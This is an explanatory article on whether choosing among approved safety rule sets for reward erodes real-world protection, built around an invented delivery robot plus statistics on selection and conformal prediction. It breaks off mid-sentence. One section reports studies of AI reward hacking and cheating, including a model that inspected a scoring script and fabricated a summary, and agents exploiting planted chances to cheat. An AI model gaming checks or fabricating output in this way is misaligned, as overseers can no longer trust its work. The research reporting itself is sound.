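# Optimization pressure on the choice of safety rules

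## The question and the terms it needs

Optimization pressure on the choice of safety rules arises when a learning system or a firm can choose which of several approved sets of limits will bind it, and chooses the one that brings the most reward or profit. In the more familiar arrangement, an engineer or a regulator sets the limits, and the system or firm does as well as it can within them. But bond issuers choose who rates them, banks have some say in how supervisors measure their risk, and some robots switch among several approved fallback controllers. It remains an open question whether choosing among approved options for profit or reward tends to favor those that prevent the least harm.

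### A robot with three approved rule sets

In an invented example, a parcel company runs a delivery robot on city pavements, and the city has approved three ways of limiting it. The Slow rules hold the robot to walking pace and stop it whenever a person comes within two metres of its front camera. The Sensor rules let it go twice as fast but brake it whenever its all-round sensors detect someone in danger. The Map rules allow the higher speed everywhere except in zones that a city map marks as busy, such as school gates and crossings. Each of these is a *rule set* (engineers more often write "constraint set"), a group of limits that apply together.

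To be approved, a rule set had to block the harmful action in all fifty situations of a simulated test suite. Slow, Sensor and Map all did. That result is their *certificate*, which means evidence, or an official approval, that a rule set meets a stated safety standard under stated test conditions. The certified rule sets form the *menu*. The company rewards the robot for deliveries per hour, and the robot's software may run under any rule set on the menu.

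Suppose the robot makes 6 deliveries an hour under Slow, 8 under Sensor and 9 under Map. Suppose also that somebody could list every harmful action that comes up in a year on real streets and check each one against the rules. Out of every hundred harmful actions, Slow would block 97, Sensor 98 and Map 90. The share a rule set blocks is its *real-world coverage*, and the harmful actions it fails to block are its *coverage gap*. Nobody knows the coverage figures when choosing a rule set. The certificates look identical, and the only known number that differs is deliveries per hour.

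A robot that chooses rules to maximize reward therefore takes Map, which protects people worst. If Map yielded 7 deliveries an hour instead of 9, the robot would take Sensor, which protects them best. Sensor yields more deliveries than Slow because it does not stop for people who are in no danger. This is *harmless permissiveness*, freedom that a rule set allows because it is precise, and that raises reward without adding harm. Map's extra deliveries come from letting the robot drive fast past people on streets where the map is blank. Deliveries per hour cannot distinguish these two sources of gain, and the answer for any real menu depends largely on which source produces most of the gain.

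### Reward and limits

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its way of acting (its policy) to increase the total reward. Without added limits, safety counts only to the extent that the reward includes it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical AI* that learners without such limits earned high total reward in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks, while accumulating safety violations.

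Constrained learning adds a limit. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the standard form, which with a single limit comes to

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $J_R(\pi)$ is its average total reward. $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost, where cost counts something unwanted such as near-collisions, and $d$ is the highest acceptable value of $J_C(\pi)$. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still far exceed $d$ on a single run. For example, a robot allowed an average of one near-collision per hundred trips could have fifty on one trip and none on the next 4,999.

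In the formula, the cost and the limit $d$ are set outside the optimization. This is true even when the limits vary, as in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), where each new task has its own constraint and the learner adapts its policy to fit. The delivery robot's menu, by contrast, allows maximization over rule sets as well as policies, so the constraint can also be adjusted to increase reward.

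### Breaking, gaming and choosing

A robot that exceeds walking pace under the Slow rules has broken them. Language models also break rules they have been given. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve models as procurement chatbots. The chatbots' instructions included an environmental regulation, and the compliant suppliers on their vendor list cost nearly twice as much as the others. Including the regulation was not enough to make the chatbots follow it.

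*Specification gaming*, which many researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. For example, the Slow rules mention only the front camera, so a robot could comply by reversing through a crowd. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a simple case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had articles to summarize, but one of the files was empty. The model opened the scoring script, found that the script checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. All the frontier models in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and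 colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained for reward in simulated regulatory settings found strategies that complied with the rules but defeated their intent.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest measurement for current models. It gave nine agents difficult assignments with a planted chance to cheat, such as a leftover file containing the answer. Averaged over ten kinds of task, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%. Because the chances to cheat were planted, these rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They also combine gaming with behavior closer to rule-breaking. In one run, for example, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a job assessment and opened a colleague's submitted designs right after writing that it should not.

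A robot can choose which rules apply to it without breaking a rule or using a trick. It can follow every limit in the Map rules, in letter and in spirit, and still hit someone on a street where the map is blank. An inspector would find nothing wrong. Stricter enforcement of the Map rules would not help, because the harm happened because the robot chose them over the Sensor rules.

Language models can identify the applicable rule correctly when no reward depends on their answer. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a hypothetical car accident and asked whether it fell under the law of Kansas, which caps damages for pain and suffering, or of Nebraska, which does not. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. However, the law dictated one right answer in this test and GPT-5 gained no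 reward for choosing either state, whereas a menu of safety rules permits every choice and gives more reward for some.

### Why a certificate can fail in use

A rule set that passes all fifty tests could still have a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Gao and colleagues give the formula for this upper limit, which is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ after $n$ independent tests with no failures. After 20 tests, the limit is 13.9%. The city's test suite therefore could not reliably distinguish a rule set that blocks 98 out of 100 harmful actions from one that blocks 95, even if its fifty situations were a fair sample of what happens on the streets.

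Safety rules that do well in a test may well do worse afterwards, because conditions change. Gao and colleagues collect some severe examples from robot benchmarks. A change of camera viewpoint cut one model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. In another benchmark, models that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0.0% when the testers varied the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Those scores measure whether the robot finished its task, not whether it acted safely, but a rule set that depends on the same kind of learned vision to spot pedestrians could fail in the same way. The Map rules can fail for a more ordinary reason, such as roadworks sending children from a school down a street that the map still marks as quiet.

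A certificate can also rest on a wrong model of the world. Many certificates in robotics are proofs rather than test results. Kushwaha and Biron describe barrier functions, which are used to prove that a machine starting in a safe region will stay there, given equations for how it moves. If the equations omit something, the machine may leave the region even though the proof is valid.

Tests on a real sidewalk delivery robot show how far off this can be. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) let an unproven controller drive while a certified fallback controller was ready to take over before the robot strayed more than one metre from its path. They then injected steering faults. When the system checked only one control step ahead (a twentieth of a second), the robot never crossed the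 one-metre limit in thousands of simulated runs that used the same equations as the certificate, but the physical robot strayed by as much as 11.44 metres. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip. Checking ten steps ahead kept the physical robot inside the limit, as long as it had only one fallback controller.

### Choosing once, or every time

An *advance choice* means picking one rule set before anyone sees the situations or results it will apply to. For example, the company chooses Map in January, and the robot runs under Map all year. A *case-by-case choice* means picking a rule set separately for each situation, after seeing what each one would allow. For example, at every corner the software checks the planned move against Slow, Sensor and Map, and the robot goes ahead if any of them permits it.

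Choosing a rule set case by case can give lower coverage than the worst rule set on the menu, because a harmful action gets through if even one rule set misses it. Slow misses 3 harmful actions in 100, Sensor misses 2 and Map misses 10. If no two of them miss the same action, 15 get through and coverage falls to 85%, below Map's 90%. If Map misses everything the other two miss, coverage stays at 90%, the highest it can be. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. If a controller may keep submitting proposals to a safety check until one passes, an error rate of $\alpha$ per proposal can grow to $1-(1-\alpha)^k$ over $k$ proposals.

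Jäger and colleagues tried a version of this on their robot, using two certified fallback controllers. One was slower but could recover from more situations, and the other was faster. The system let the unproven controller carry on if either fallback could certify the move, and during a recovery it switched to the faster fallback as soon as the certificate allowed. In the idealized simulation, the pairing let the unproven controller drift an average of 0.439 metres from the path before a takeover, compared with 0.406 and 0.392 metres when each fallback was used alone, and the robot still never broke the limit.

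On the physical robot, with the ten-step check, each fallback alone kept within the limit in all its interventions, 45 for the faster one and 41 for the slower. Used together, they broke it in 3 of 43, by at most 11 centimetres. These violations happened when the system switched directly to the faster controller in the middle of a recovery, and a fifteen-step check eliminated them. Three violations on one robot are weak evidence, and with a five-step check, where everything failed often, the pair did no worse overall than the fallbacks did alone. Still, the ten-step result fits the pattern the arithmetic predicts, in which two options pass separately but fail in combination.

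### The question in a weak and a strong form

The weak form of the question is whether choosing a rule set for reward lowers expected real-world coverage, compared with drawing one at random from the same menu. The strong form is whether choosing for reward selects the rule set with the lowest coverage.

Both the weak and strong forms hold with the robot's original figures. A random draw gives 95% coverage on average, while the reward-driven choice gives 90%, the minimum. If a fourth rule set with 93% coverage and 10 deliveries an hour is added, the robot chooses it. The average for a random draw is then 94.5%, so the weak form still holds, but the strong form fails because Map, which the robot does not choose, has lower coverage. The strong form requires the highest-reward rule set to have the lowest coverage, which is a strict condition, while the weak form requires only a tendency in that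 direction.

The size of the effect should depend on *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly the choice follows reward. This pressure grows with the number of options and the effort spent comparing them. A company that simulates a month of deliveries under each of three hundred rule sets exerts far more of it than one that skims three brochures.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test either form directly. Such an experiment would need a learner that chooses among separately certified rule sets to earn reward. It would also need to measure how much harm each rule set allows in use, including the sets the learner does not choose. Jäger and colleagues' robot comes closest, but its engineers wrote the selection rule (take the fastest certified recovery) without using reward to shape it.

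In an older study, summarized by Kushwaha and Biron, Perkins and Barto (2002) designed several control laws for a simulated pendulum and let a reinforcement learner choose when to switch among them to earn reward. Their proof covered every possible pattern of switching, so no choice could undo the guarantee, and the learner also learned faster. This result is encouraging for menus whose certificate also covers how the learner chooses. It leaves open what happens when the equations behind the proof are wrong, which is the source of coverage gaps.

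*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result on menus that self-interested choosers cannot abuse. In its model, a regulator offers AI providers a menu of licences, each tying what a provider may charge to how its system performs on test data. Providers pay an entry fee and take the licence that pays best. The regulator can keep every non-compliant provider out and every compliant one in only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing (the exact condition is that the failing distributions of test evidence form a closed, convex set). Otherwise a provider with two failing models can alternate between them at random and pass. Checklists of several separate requirements typically violate this condition. The regulator in this model designs the whole menu around the provider's self-interest, whereas the city in the robot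 example approved Slow, Sensor and Map one at a time.

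## How choosing among rules changes what they guarantee

The delivery robot's menu has only three rule sets, with invented figures, so it shows little about reward-driven choice in general. A simple statistical model gives the expected loss of coverage on a menu of any size, and the conditions under which that loss disappears or becomes a gain.

### Splitting the reward into two parts

In the model, the reward under rule set $i$ is

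$$R_i = P_i + \lambda G_i$$

Here $P_i$ is harmless permissiveness, in deliveries per hour, and $G_i$ is the coverage gap, in missed harmful actions per hundred. $\lambda$ is the number of deliveries per hour that each missed action adds.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25. Map misses 10 harmful actions in 100, so 2.5 of its 9 deliveries come from its gap and 6.5 from harmless permissiveness. Sensor misses 2, so 0.5 of its 8 deliveries come from its gap and 7.5 from harmless permissiveness. Slow gets 0.75 from its gap and 5.25 from harmless permissiveness. If gaps added no deliveries, the robot would choose Sensor. With $P$ held fixed, Map yields more deliveries than Sensor once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.125.

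### The expected gap of the best-paying rule set

Suppose the city approves $K$ rule sets. Across them, $P$ and $G$ vary independently and are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_G$. The robot picks the rule set with the highest reward. We want to know how much larger than average we should expect its gap to be.

The reward is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_P^2+\lambda^2\sigma_G^2}$. On average, the highest of $K$ rewards is $m_K$ of these standard deviations above the mean, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The blog post *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $K$ such draws. By symmetry, $m_K$ is half that distance, or about 1.54 for ten draws and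 2.51 for a hundred.

Only part of the winner's lead comes from its gap. For every unit by which a rule set's reward exceeds the average, its gap exceeds the average by an expected $\lambda\sigma_G^2/(\sigma_P^2+\lambda^2\sigma_G^2)$. This is the covariance of gap and reward divided by the variance of reward, which is the slope of an ordinary regression line. Multiplying the slope by the expected lead gives

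$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}]-\mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{\lambda\sigma_G^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_P^2+\lambda^2\sigma_G^2}}\; m_K$$

The expected gap of a randomly drawn rule set is the average gap, so the answer to the weak form of the question is yes whenever that average is positive.

If $\lambda = 1$ and precision and gaps have equal standard deviations, they contribute equally to differences in reward. The chosen set's gap then exceeds the average by 1.09 standard deviations when there are ten sets to choose from and by 1.77 when there are a hundred. If the approved sets miss 5 harmful actions in 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the set with the highest reward misses about 7.2 when chosen from ten and about 8.5 when chosen from a hundred. If harmless permissiveness varies three times as much as the gap, the excess with ten sets falls to 0.49 standard deviations, and the chosen set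 misses about 6.

Each added rule set has less effect than the last. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on picking the best of many model outputs, cites the classical result that $m_K$ is never more than $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ and approaches that value as $K$ grows. It takes more than 500 rule sets to double the effect of choosing among ten. The number of rule sets can matter less than how much they differ in precision compared with how much they differ in coverage.

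### When gaps pay and when they cost

Choosing rules for reward raises or lowers coverage depending on the sign of $\lambda$. The table gives the expected excess gap in standard deviations of $G$.

| Condition | 10 rule sets | 100 rule sets |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_P = 0$, $\lambda > 0$ | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| $\sigma_P = \sigma_G$, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| $\sigma_P = 3\sigma_G$, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.49 | 0.79 |
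| $\lambda = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma_P = \sigma_G$, $\lambda = -1$ | −1.09 | −1.77 |

The strong form, in which the robot always ends up under the rule set with the lowest coverage, holds only when $\sigma_P = 0$ and $\lambda$ is positive. All the approved sets are then equally precise, so any difference in reward comes from the gaps. If precision varies, the robot only tends to end up under the set with the lowest coverage. With two sets to choose from, $\lambda = 1$, and equal standard deviations for precision and the gap, the robot picks the set with the larger gap 75% of the time. This falls to 60% if precision varies three times as much as the gap.

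When $\lambda = 0$, missed harms don't affect deliveries, so choosing rule sets by reward doesn't change expected coverage. When $\lambda$ is negative, failures reduce reward. For example, a robot that hits someone may drop its parcel and need repairs. A robot that chooses by reward then tends to find the rule sets that protect people best, and a larger menu of rule sets helps it do so.

For a real company, $\lambda$ is the time saved by driving fast past people minus the cost of collisions to the company. A fine for each collision lowers $\lambda$, and a large enough fine makes it negative. But the fine affects the choice of rules only if the figures that the robot compares include that cost. If the company compares rule sets by running them through the city's fifty test situations, it will record the time that Map saves on unmarked streets but no collisions, because every approved set passed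 every test. It could then choose as though $\lambda$ were positive even if collisions on real streets would cancel the gain.

### Choosing again for every action

The formula applies when the rule is chosen in advance. If the approved sets all have the same gap, $\sigma_G$ is zero and choosing in advance cannot do damage, though choosing case by case still can.

Suppose ten rule sets each miss 1% of harmful actions, and an action goes ahead if any one of them approves it. If the ten sets miss exactly the same actions, 1% of harmful actions get through. If their misses are independent, the share is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If no two sets miss the same action, it is 10%. These shares apply if the robot proposes the same harmful actions whatever the rules are. A robot that learns which harmful actions earn reward will propose more of the ones that some rule set lets through, and the share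 can then rise above 10%.

The city could instead require all ten sets to allow an action. A harmful action then gets through only if every set misses it. The chance of that is still 1% if the misses coincide, but it is one in $10^{20}$ if they are independent and zero if they never overlap. Ten rule sets built on different sensors and maps are therefore a strong defense when all of them must allow an action, but a weak one when a single approval is enough. If all ten rely on the same camera, the number of approvals required makes little difference.

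Requiring all ten rule sets to allow an action stops many harmless actions, so a learner rewarded for deliveries does better when it can choose among the sets. If each set stops 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others, requiring all ten stops 40% of them, while requiring only one stops almost none. One compromise is to require any two of the ten. If the sets miss harmful actions independently, this reduces the share that get through from 9.6%, when one set is enough, to 0.43%, and still stops almost no harmless actions. It helps little if the misses tend to coincide.

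Later sections cover corresponding theorems for bond issuers choosing among credit ratings and for statisticians choosing the smallest of several prediction sets.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing a rule in advance is subject to what decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

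The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00, which were too low because of a simulation error.

In the rule-set model, harmless permissiveness corresponds to true value and the gain from gaps corresponds to error. With three equally precise rule sets, the formula gives an excess gap of 0.85 standard deviations, as in Smith and Winkler's example. An important difference is that Smith and Winkler's decision maker never receives the error and so is disappointed, whereas a robot that picks Map does make nine deliveries an hour. Pedestrians bear the loss, and the company sees no shortfall that it could learn from.

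Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to adjust each estimate for its likely error before comparing them. The city could make a similar correction. If it learned that a company had chosen the best-paying of ten approved sets, it would expect 7.2 misses in 100 instead of 5. But it would need to know $\lambda$ and both standard deviations, and it can't get any of these from fifty passed tests.

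Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the same selection formula on real data. Their language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the version that scored best on a small set of questions competed to replace the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 questions not used for selection, then compared the fraction of the winner's measured lead that was real with the fraction the formula implied. Across nine settings, the normal-distribution form of the formula was off by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study selected instructions for accuracy rather than safety rules for deliveries, but the result suggests that the formula holds up in practice.

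### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the more general idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it to guide decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways it can happen. All four can affect a set of candidate safety rules, but the formula captures only one.

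In the *regressional* variant of Goodhart's law, a measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Deliveries per hour are a similarly rough guide to how precise a rule set is. Manheim and Garrabrant write that any inexact measure has this effect, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to correct for, by using Bayesian estimates. Both can be right about the menu of rule sets, because the city can correct what it expects of the chosen set while the robot keeps choosing whichever set yields the most deliveries.

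In the *extremal* variant, very high values of the measure come from conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. A rule set that earns twice as much as its rivals might do so because it treats a dead sensor as a clear road. In the *causal* variant, acting on the measure changes the relationship itself. Once every company sends fast robots down the streets that the map leaves blank, those streets are busier than when surveyors drew the map.

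The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own goals. A firm that sells rule sets to parcel companies has reason to write ones that pass fifty tests but leave profitable gaps. Doing so raises the menu's average gap, and the formula omits this increase because it gives only the excess over that average. For the same reason, comparing the chosen set with a random draw from the menu would understate the harm.

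### Gaps that are not normally distributed

A coverage gap cannot be negative, and most certified rule sets probably have small gaps, while a few have large ones. Suppose that 95 of 100 certified sets each miss 2 in 100 harmful actions and the other five each miss 40 in 100. The average is 3.9, with a standard deviation of about 8.3. For $\lambda = 1$ and equal standard deviations, the formula predicts an excess of about 15, but the robot almost always picks one of the five bad sets, so the actual excess is about 36.

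*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives theoretical support for this concern. It studies a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. The correlation can turn negative with power-law errors, where extreme values are much more common. By the paper's rough guide, even a measure that correlates 0.99 with the goal can be counterproductive for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%, or about the best of seven options.

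Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In the limit of extreme selection, the selected options are on average no better than unselected ones if the error is independent of true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with the tail of true value. In the menu, the winning rule set would then have only average precision and would lead only because of its gap. With light-tailed independent errors, true value keeps rising with selection. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Nobody appears to have made the same measurement for the coverage gaps of certified rule sets. A gap can't strictly have a heavy tail, since it can't exceed 100 in 100, but the example of the five bad sets shows that a gap can cause trouble without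 one.

### Precision and gaps that go together

The formula also assumes that precise rule sets are as likely as imprecise ones to have large gaps. The best available evidence comes from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which measured how often 21 open language models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates across models was −0.032, which is practically zero.

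That near-zero correlation seems to support independence, but the model with the fewest needless refusals can still comply with many harmful requests. On a benchmark of borderline prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused the fewest harmless requests of all 21 models, 0.26%, but complied with 29.71% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. A developer who chose DeepSeek-R1-7B over Qwen-2.5-7B for its lower refusal rate would reduce needless refusals by about half a percentage point and increase harmful compliance more than 180-fold.

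Some rule sets block fewer harmless actions but also catch fewer harmful ones. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of add-on defenses for language models, describes a defense whose way of avoiding needless refusals also made it worse at blocking unsafe prompts. This trade-off is expected whenever rule sets differ mainly in how strict they are. If they differ in the quality of their sensors, those that block fewer harmless actions should also catch more harmful ones, because a better sensor improves both.

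If $r$ is the correlation between $P$ and $G$, the excess gap becomes

$$\frac{\lambda\sigma_G^2 + r\sigma_P\sigma_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_P^2+\lambda^2\sigma_G^2+2\lambda r\sigma_P\sigma_G}}\; m_K$$

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a coefficient of the same form for a goal and an error that are jointly normal. For ten sets, $\lambda = 1$ and equal standard deviations, a correlation of 0.5 between precision and gap raises the excess from 1.09 to 1.33, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.77. When $\lambda = 0$, the robot gains nothing from gaps, but a correlation of 0.5 still raises the excess from 0 to 0.77, because the rule sets that leave the robot freest also tend to have the largest gaps. If precision varies three times as much as the gap and $\lambda = 1$, choosing for reward improves coverage whenever the correlation is below −1/3.

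### Telling the rule sets apart

Finally, the model assumes the robot knows exactly how many deliveries each rule set would yield. A real learner has to estimate this from trial runs, so it selects partly for luck. When Hu and Tang used only 16 questions for selection, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its rivals was real. Under the normal model, the excess gap is multiplied by the square root of that fraction. A robot this poorly informed would have an excess of 0.11 to 0.78 standard deviations where an exactly informed one would have 1.09. Longer trials would increase the robot's deliveries and, wherever gaps help it make more deliveries, the gap too.

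## Choosing the smallest of several valid prediction sets

Statisticians have calculated exactly how much damage case-by-case choice does when the options are *prediction sets*. A prediction set is a forecast that gives a range of answers instead of one, such as the stretch of pavement where a pedestrian might be in two seconds. Its *statistical coverage* is the probability that it contains the true answer. Every available set has the same certificate, a proof that its statistical coverage is at least, say, 95%. If the delivery robot has to keep out of the whole stretch, it makes more deliveries when the stretch is short, so a robot that chooses for reward will use the smallest set available.

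### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for building such sets around any forecasting program, or predictor. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the company needs a trained predictor and some recordings that it did not use for training. Suppose those recordings show 99 pedestrians.

1. Run the predictor on all 99 recordings and note how many metres each forecast is off. These errors are the calibration scores.
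2. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 1.2 metres.
3. For each new pedestrian, the prediction set is every position within 1.2 metres of the forecast.

In general, with $n$ recordings and an accepted miss rate $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest calibration score. If $s(x,y)$ is the score that answer $y$ would get for input $x$, the prediction set and its guarantee are

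$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}, \qquad \Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new pedestrian's error is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. This holds however poor the predictor is, but a poor predictor's large errors make the prediction sets wide.

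The guarantee is an average over pedestrians. If five in six pedestrians are adults, a predictor whose sets contain the true position for 99% of adults but only 75% of children has 95% statistical coverage.

### Two examples

Suppose the company has $K$ predictors with valid 95% sets, and the robot uses whichever set is smallest for each pedestrian. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a worst case in which one predictor, picked at random for each input, returns an empty set and all the others return every possible answer. Each predictor misses with probability $1/K$, so with 20 predictors each has 95% coverage. But the smallest set is always the empty one, so the robot has zero coverage. If the robot instead picked a predictor at random, it would keep 95% coverage.

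The weak form of the question therefore holds here to the fullest extent possible. The strong form understates the loss, because even the worst available predictor has 95% coverage.

*Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Kuchibhotla, 2021) points out that the chosen set can miss only if at least one of the $K$ sets misses, which has probability at most $K\alpha$. The worst case reaches this limit, so no stronger guarantee is possible without more information about the sets.

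Hegazy and colleagues concede that the example is arguably pathological, because the misses are perfectly coordinated. In their second example, each predictor independently returns every answer with probability $1-\alpha$ and an empty set with probability $\alpha$. The smallest set misses whenever any predictor returns an empty set, which happens with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. With ten predictors and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 40%, not far below the 50% limit. The same formula applies to ten independent rule sets when one approval is enough.

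### Why small sets miss more often

In both examples, a set's size shows whether it misses. The connection is weaker in real sets, but it still exists. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that a set containing every possible label cannot miss, so all the misses fall among the other sets. If 10% of all sets miss and 40% of all sets contain every label, the remaining sets miss one time in six. The miss rate rises in this way even with a single predictor, if people pay attention only to its informative sets.

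A set can also be small because its predictor is good. Hegazy and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity equal to the absolute value of $X$ plus some noise. One predictor forecasts $X$, which is accurate when $X$ is positive, and the other forecasts $-X$, which is accurate when $X$ is negative. The researchers made both predictors' intervals stricter to protect the guarantee, then chose between the two for each input. Either predictor alone needed intervals about 30% wider on average for the same coverage, so this gain is harmless permissiveness.

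Choosing the smallest set can lower coverage if the 95% holds only on average and not for every kind of input. Suppose that a second pedestrian predictor covers 94% of adults and all children, which again averages to 95%. If the predictor with lower coverage in each group also gives the smaller set, the robot uses the first predictor for children and the second for adults. Overall coverage then falls to about 91%, and coverage for children is 75%. If both predictors covered 95% of each group, switching between them by group would not lower coverage. The company could achieve this by calibrating on adults and children separately, although each group would contain further differences that the robot could exploit in the same way.

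### Paying for the right to choose

The simplest repair is to make every set stricter. If each of the $K$ sets misses with probability at most $\alpha/K$, the smallest misses with probability at most $\alpha$, however the sets are related. With ten predictors, each set needs 99.5% coverage for the smallest to have 95%. This takes at least 199 recordings, because with fewer, the cut-off would lie beyond the largest score and the set would be infinite. The correction is almost exact in the coin-flip example, where the predictors are independent. Ten sets that each miss 0.5% of the time give a smallest set that misses 4.9% of the time.

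Hegazy and colleagues offer a cheaper repair, which is to limit how strongly the choice follows size. Before seeing any sets, the company fixes a probability $b_i$ for each predictor, for example one in ten. After seeing the sizes, the robot picks at random, with probabilities $p_i$ that favor small sets but never exceed $e^{\eta}b_i$. Let $M_i$ equal 1 if set $i$ misses and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\Pr(\text{miss})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i M_i\Big]\le e^{\eta}\sum_i b_i\Pr(M_i=1)\le \alpha e^{\eta}$$

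This is *stable selection*. The full bound is $\alpha e^{\eta}+\tau+\nu$, where $\tau$ is the total probability by which the $p_i$ may exceed their caps and $\nu$ is the chance of an input for which the caps fail altogether. The methods in the paper have $\nu = 0$. The best of them, MinSE, gives the smallest set as much probability as its cap allows, then the next smallest, and so on. The following table shows the effects of $\eta$ with ten predictors and $\tau = 0$. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

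| $e^{\eta}$ | What the robot does | Coverage each set needs for 95% after selection | Extra width of each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks any of the ten at random | 95% | 0% |
| 2 | Picks one of the five smallest at random | 97.5% | 14% |
| 5 | Picks one of the two smallest at random | 99% | 31% |
| 10 | Always picks the smallest | 99.5% | 43% |

The parameter $\eta$ measures selection pressure, and the table shows how much correction each level requires. The random draw is at one end of the range and needs no correction, while the $\alpha/K$ rule is at the other end. Choosing the smallest set helps if the sets differ in size by more than the width the correction adds.

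The bound is exact in the worst case, where the robot misses with probability $e^{\eta}/K+\tau$. It is also nearly exact for coin flips. When Hegazy and colleagues made each coin-flip predictor stricter by the required amount and simulated the selection, coverage was very close to $1-\alpha$, especially with many predictors. For example, if 100 predictors each miss 2.5% of the time, an average of 2.5 return an empty set. With $e^{\eta}=2$, the robot picks each of these with probability 2%, so it misses 5% of the time. A company can avoid the randomness by using a weighted majority vote among the sets instead, but this doubles the guaranteed limit on misses.

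These bounds can be too cautious on real data, so Hegazy and colleagues add a third repair that measures the effect of the choice directly. The company sets aside some of its recordings and uses them to decide how the robot will choose. It then applies that method of choosing to each remaining recording, notes how the error ranks among the chosen predictor's errors, and sets the cut-off from those ranks. Because calibration comes after selection, this restores the full guarantee without enlarging the sets.

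The experiments compared the repairs on three standard datasets and one synthetic one, with a coverage target of 90%. Each predictor was trained on only some regions of the data, so different predictors did well on different inputs. Recalibration came close to 90% coverage and gave the shortest intervals on average. Stable selection alone exceeded the target, and on one real dataset its intervals were wider than those of the competing methods. When all the predictors were trained on the same mixture of data, one of them was usually best everywhere, and stable selection gave wider sets than methods that picked the predictor whose sets were smallest on average.

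### Choosing one predictor for its average size

That simpler approach is close to an advance choice. The company compares the predictors' average widths on its recordings, picks one, and uses it for every pedestrian. Yang and Kuchibhotla proved that with $n$ calibration cases and no correction at all, coverage is still at least

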